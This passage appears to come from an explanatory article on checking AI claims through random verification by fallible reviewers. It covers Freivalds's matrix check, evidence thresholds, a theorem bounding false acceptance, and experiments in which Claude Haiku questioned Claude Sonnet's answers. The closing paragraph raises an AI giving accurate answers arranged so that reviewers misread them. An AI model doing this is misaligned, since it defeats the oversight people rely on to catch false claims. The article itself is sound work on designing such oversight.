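| 1 in 100 | 459 | 1% |

Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 check for matrix multiplication belongs in the top row. To test whether A times B equals C, the reviewer picks a random column vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, and computing them takes much less work than multiplying A by B.

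The organiser could also check each of the 100 requirements once. This would find the flaw unless the organiser misread that item, and a good schedule would pass 37% of the time instead of 1%. Alternatively, a second person could repeat every failed check before the organiser rejects the schedule. If their errors are independent, both would misread the same sound item only once in 10,000 checks, and about 95% of good schedules would pass 459 random checks. This helps much less if both people misread a confusing timetable in the same way.

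In the full model, error rates can vary and questions can depend on earlier answers. Each check must have a known minimum chance of being done properly and, when it is, a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. Each pass then adds a fixed amount of evidence, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold chosen in advance. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc proved that no AI system can get a false claim accepted more often than the chosen error rate, however it adapts its answers. The probability that a true claim survives is at least the probability that every answer is adequate and the reviewer performs every check properly.

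With 100 requirements, a 5% error rate and a reviewer who does 90% of checks properly, reaching the threshold takes 332 passes. The guaranteed chance that a true claim survives is then less than one in a quadrillion. If only a fifth of the questions are random and the rest follow up on the AI's answers, reaching the threshold takes 1,663. The follow-up questions may well find real problems, but they add no guaranteed evidence unless someone can show how often they would expose a false claim.

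Experiments with AI models in both roles show that questioning can be unreliable without prescribed checks. In one pairing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of the false first answers unchanged and 67% of the true ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the false ones and 25% of the true ones. Newer models might do better, but a user could not have told from these conversations alone whether Haiku was accepting true answers more often than false ones.

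The model excludes contested judgements, because it requires every statement to be definitely true or false. A reviewer could still use it to check much of a research paper, for instance by listing every figure the paper takes from another source and checking a random sample. To use it to judge importance, somebody would first have to list the requirements that an important paper must meet.

The model depends on error rates for human reviewers that nobody has yet measured. An average from a laboratory study would not be enough, because the rates have to hold at every point in every possible conversation. An AI system could give accurate answers but arrange them so that the reviewer is more likely to misread them.
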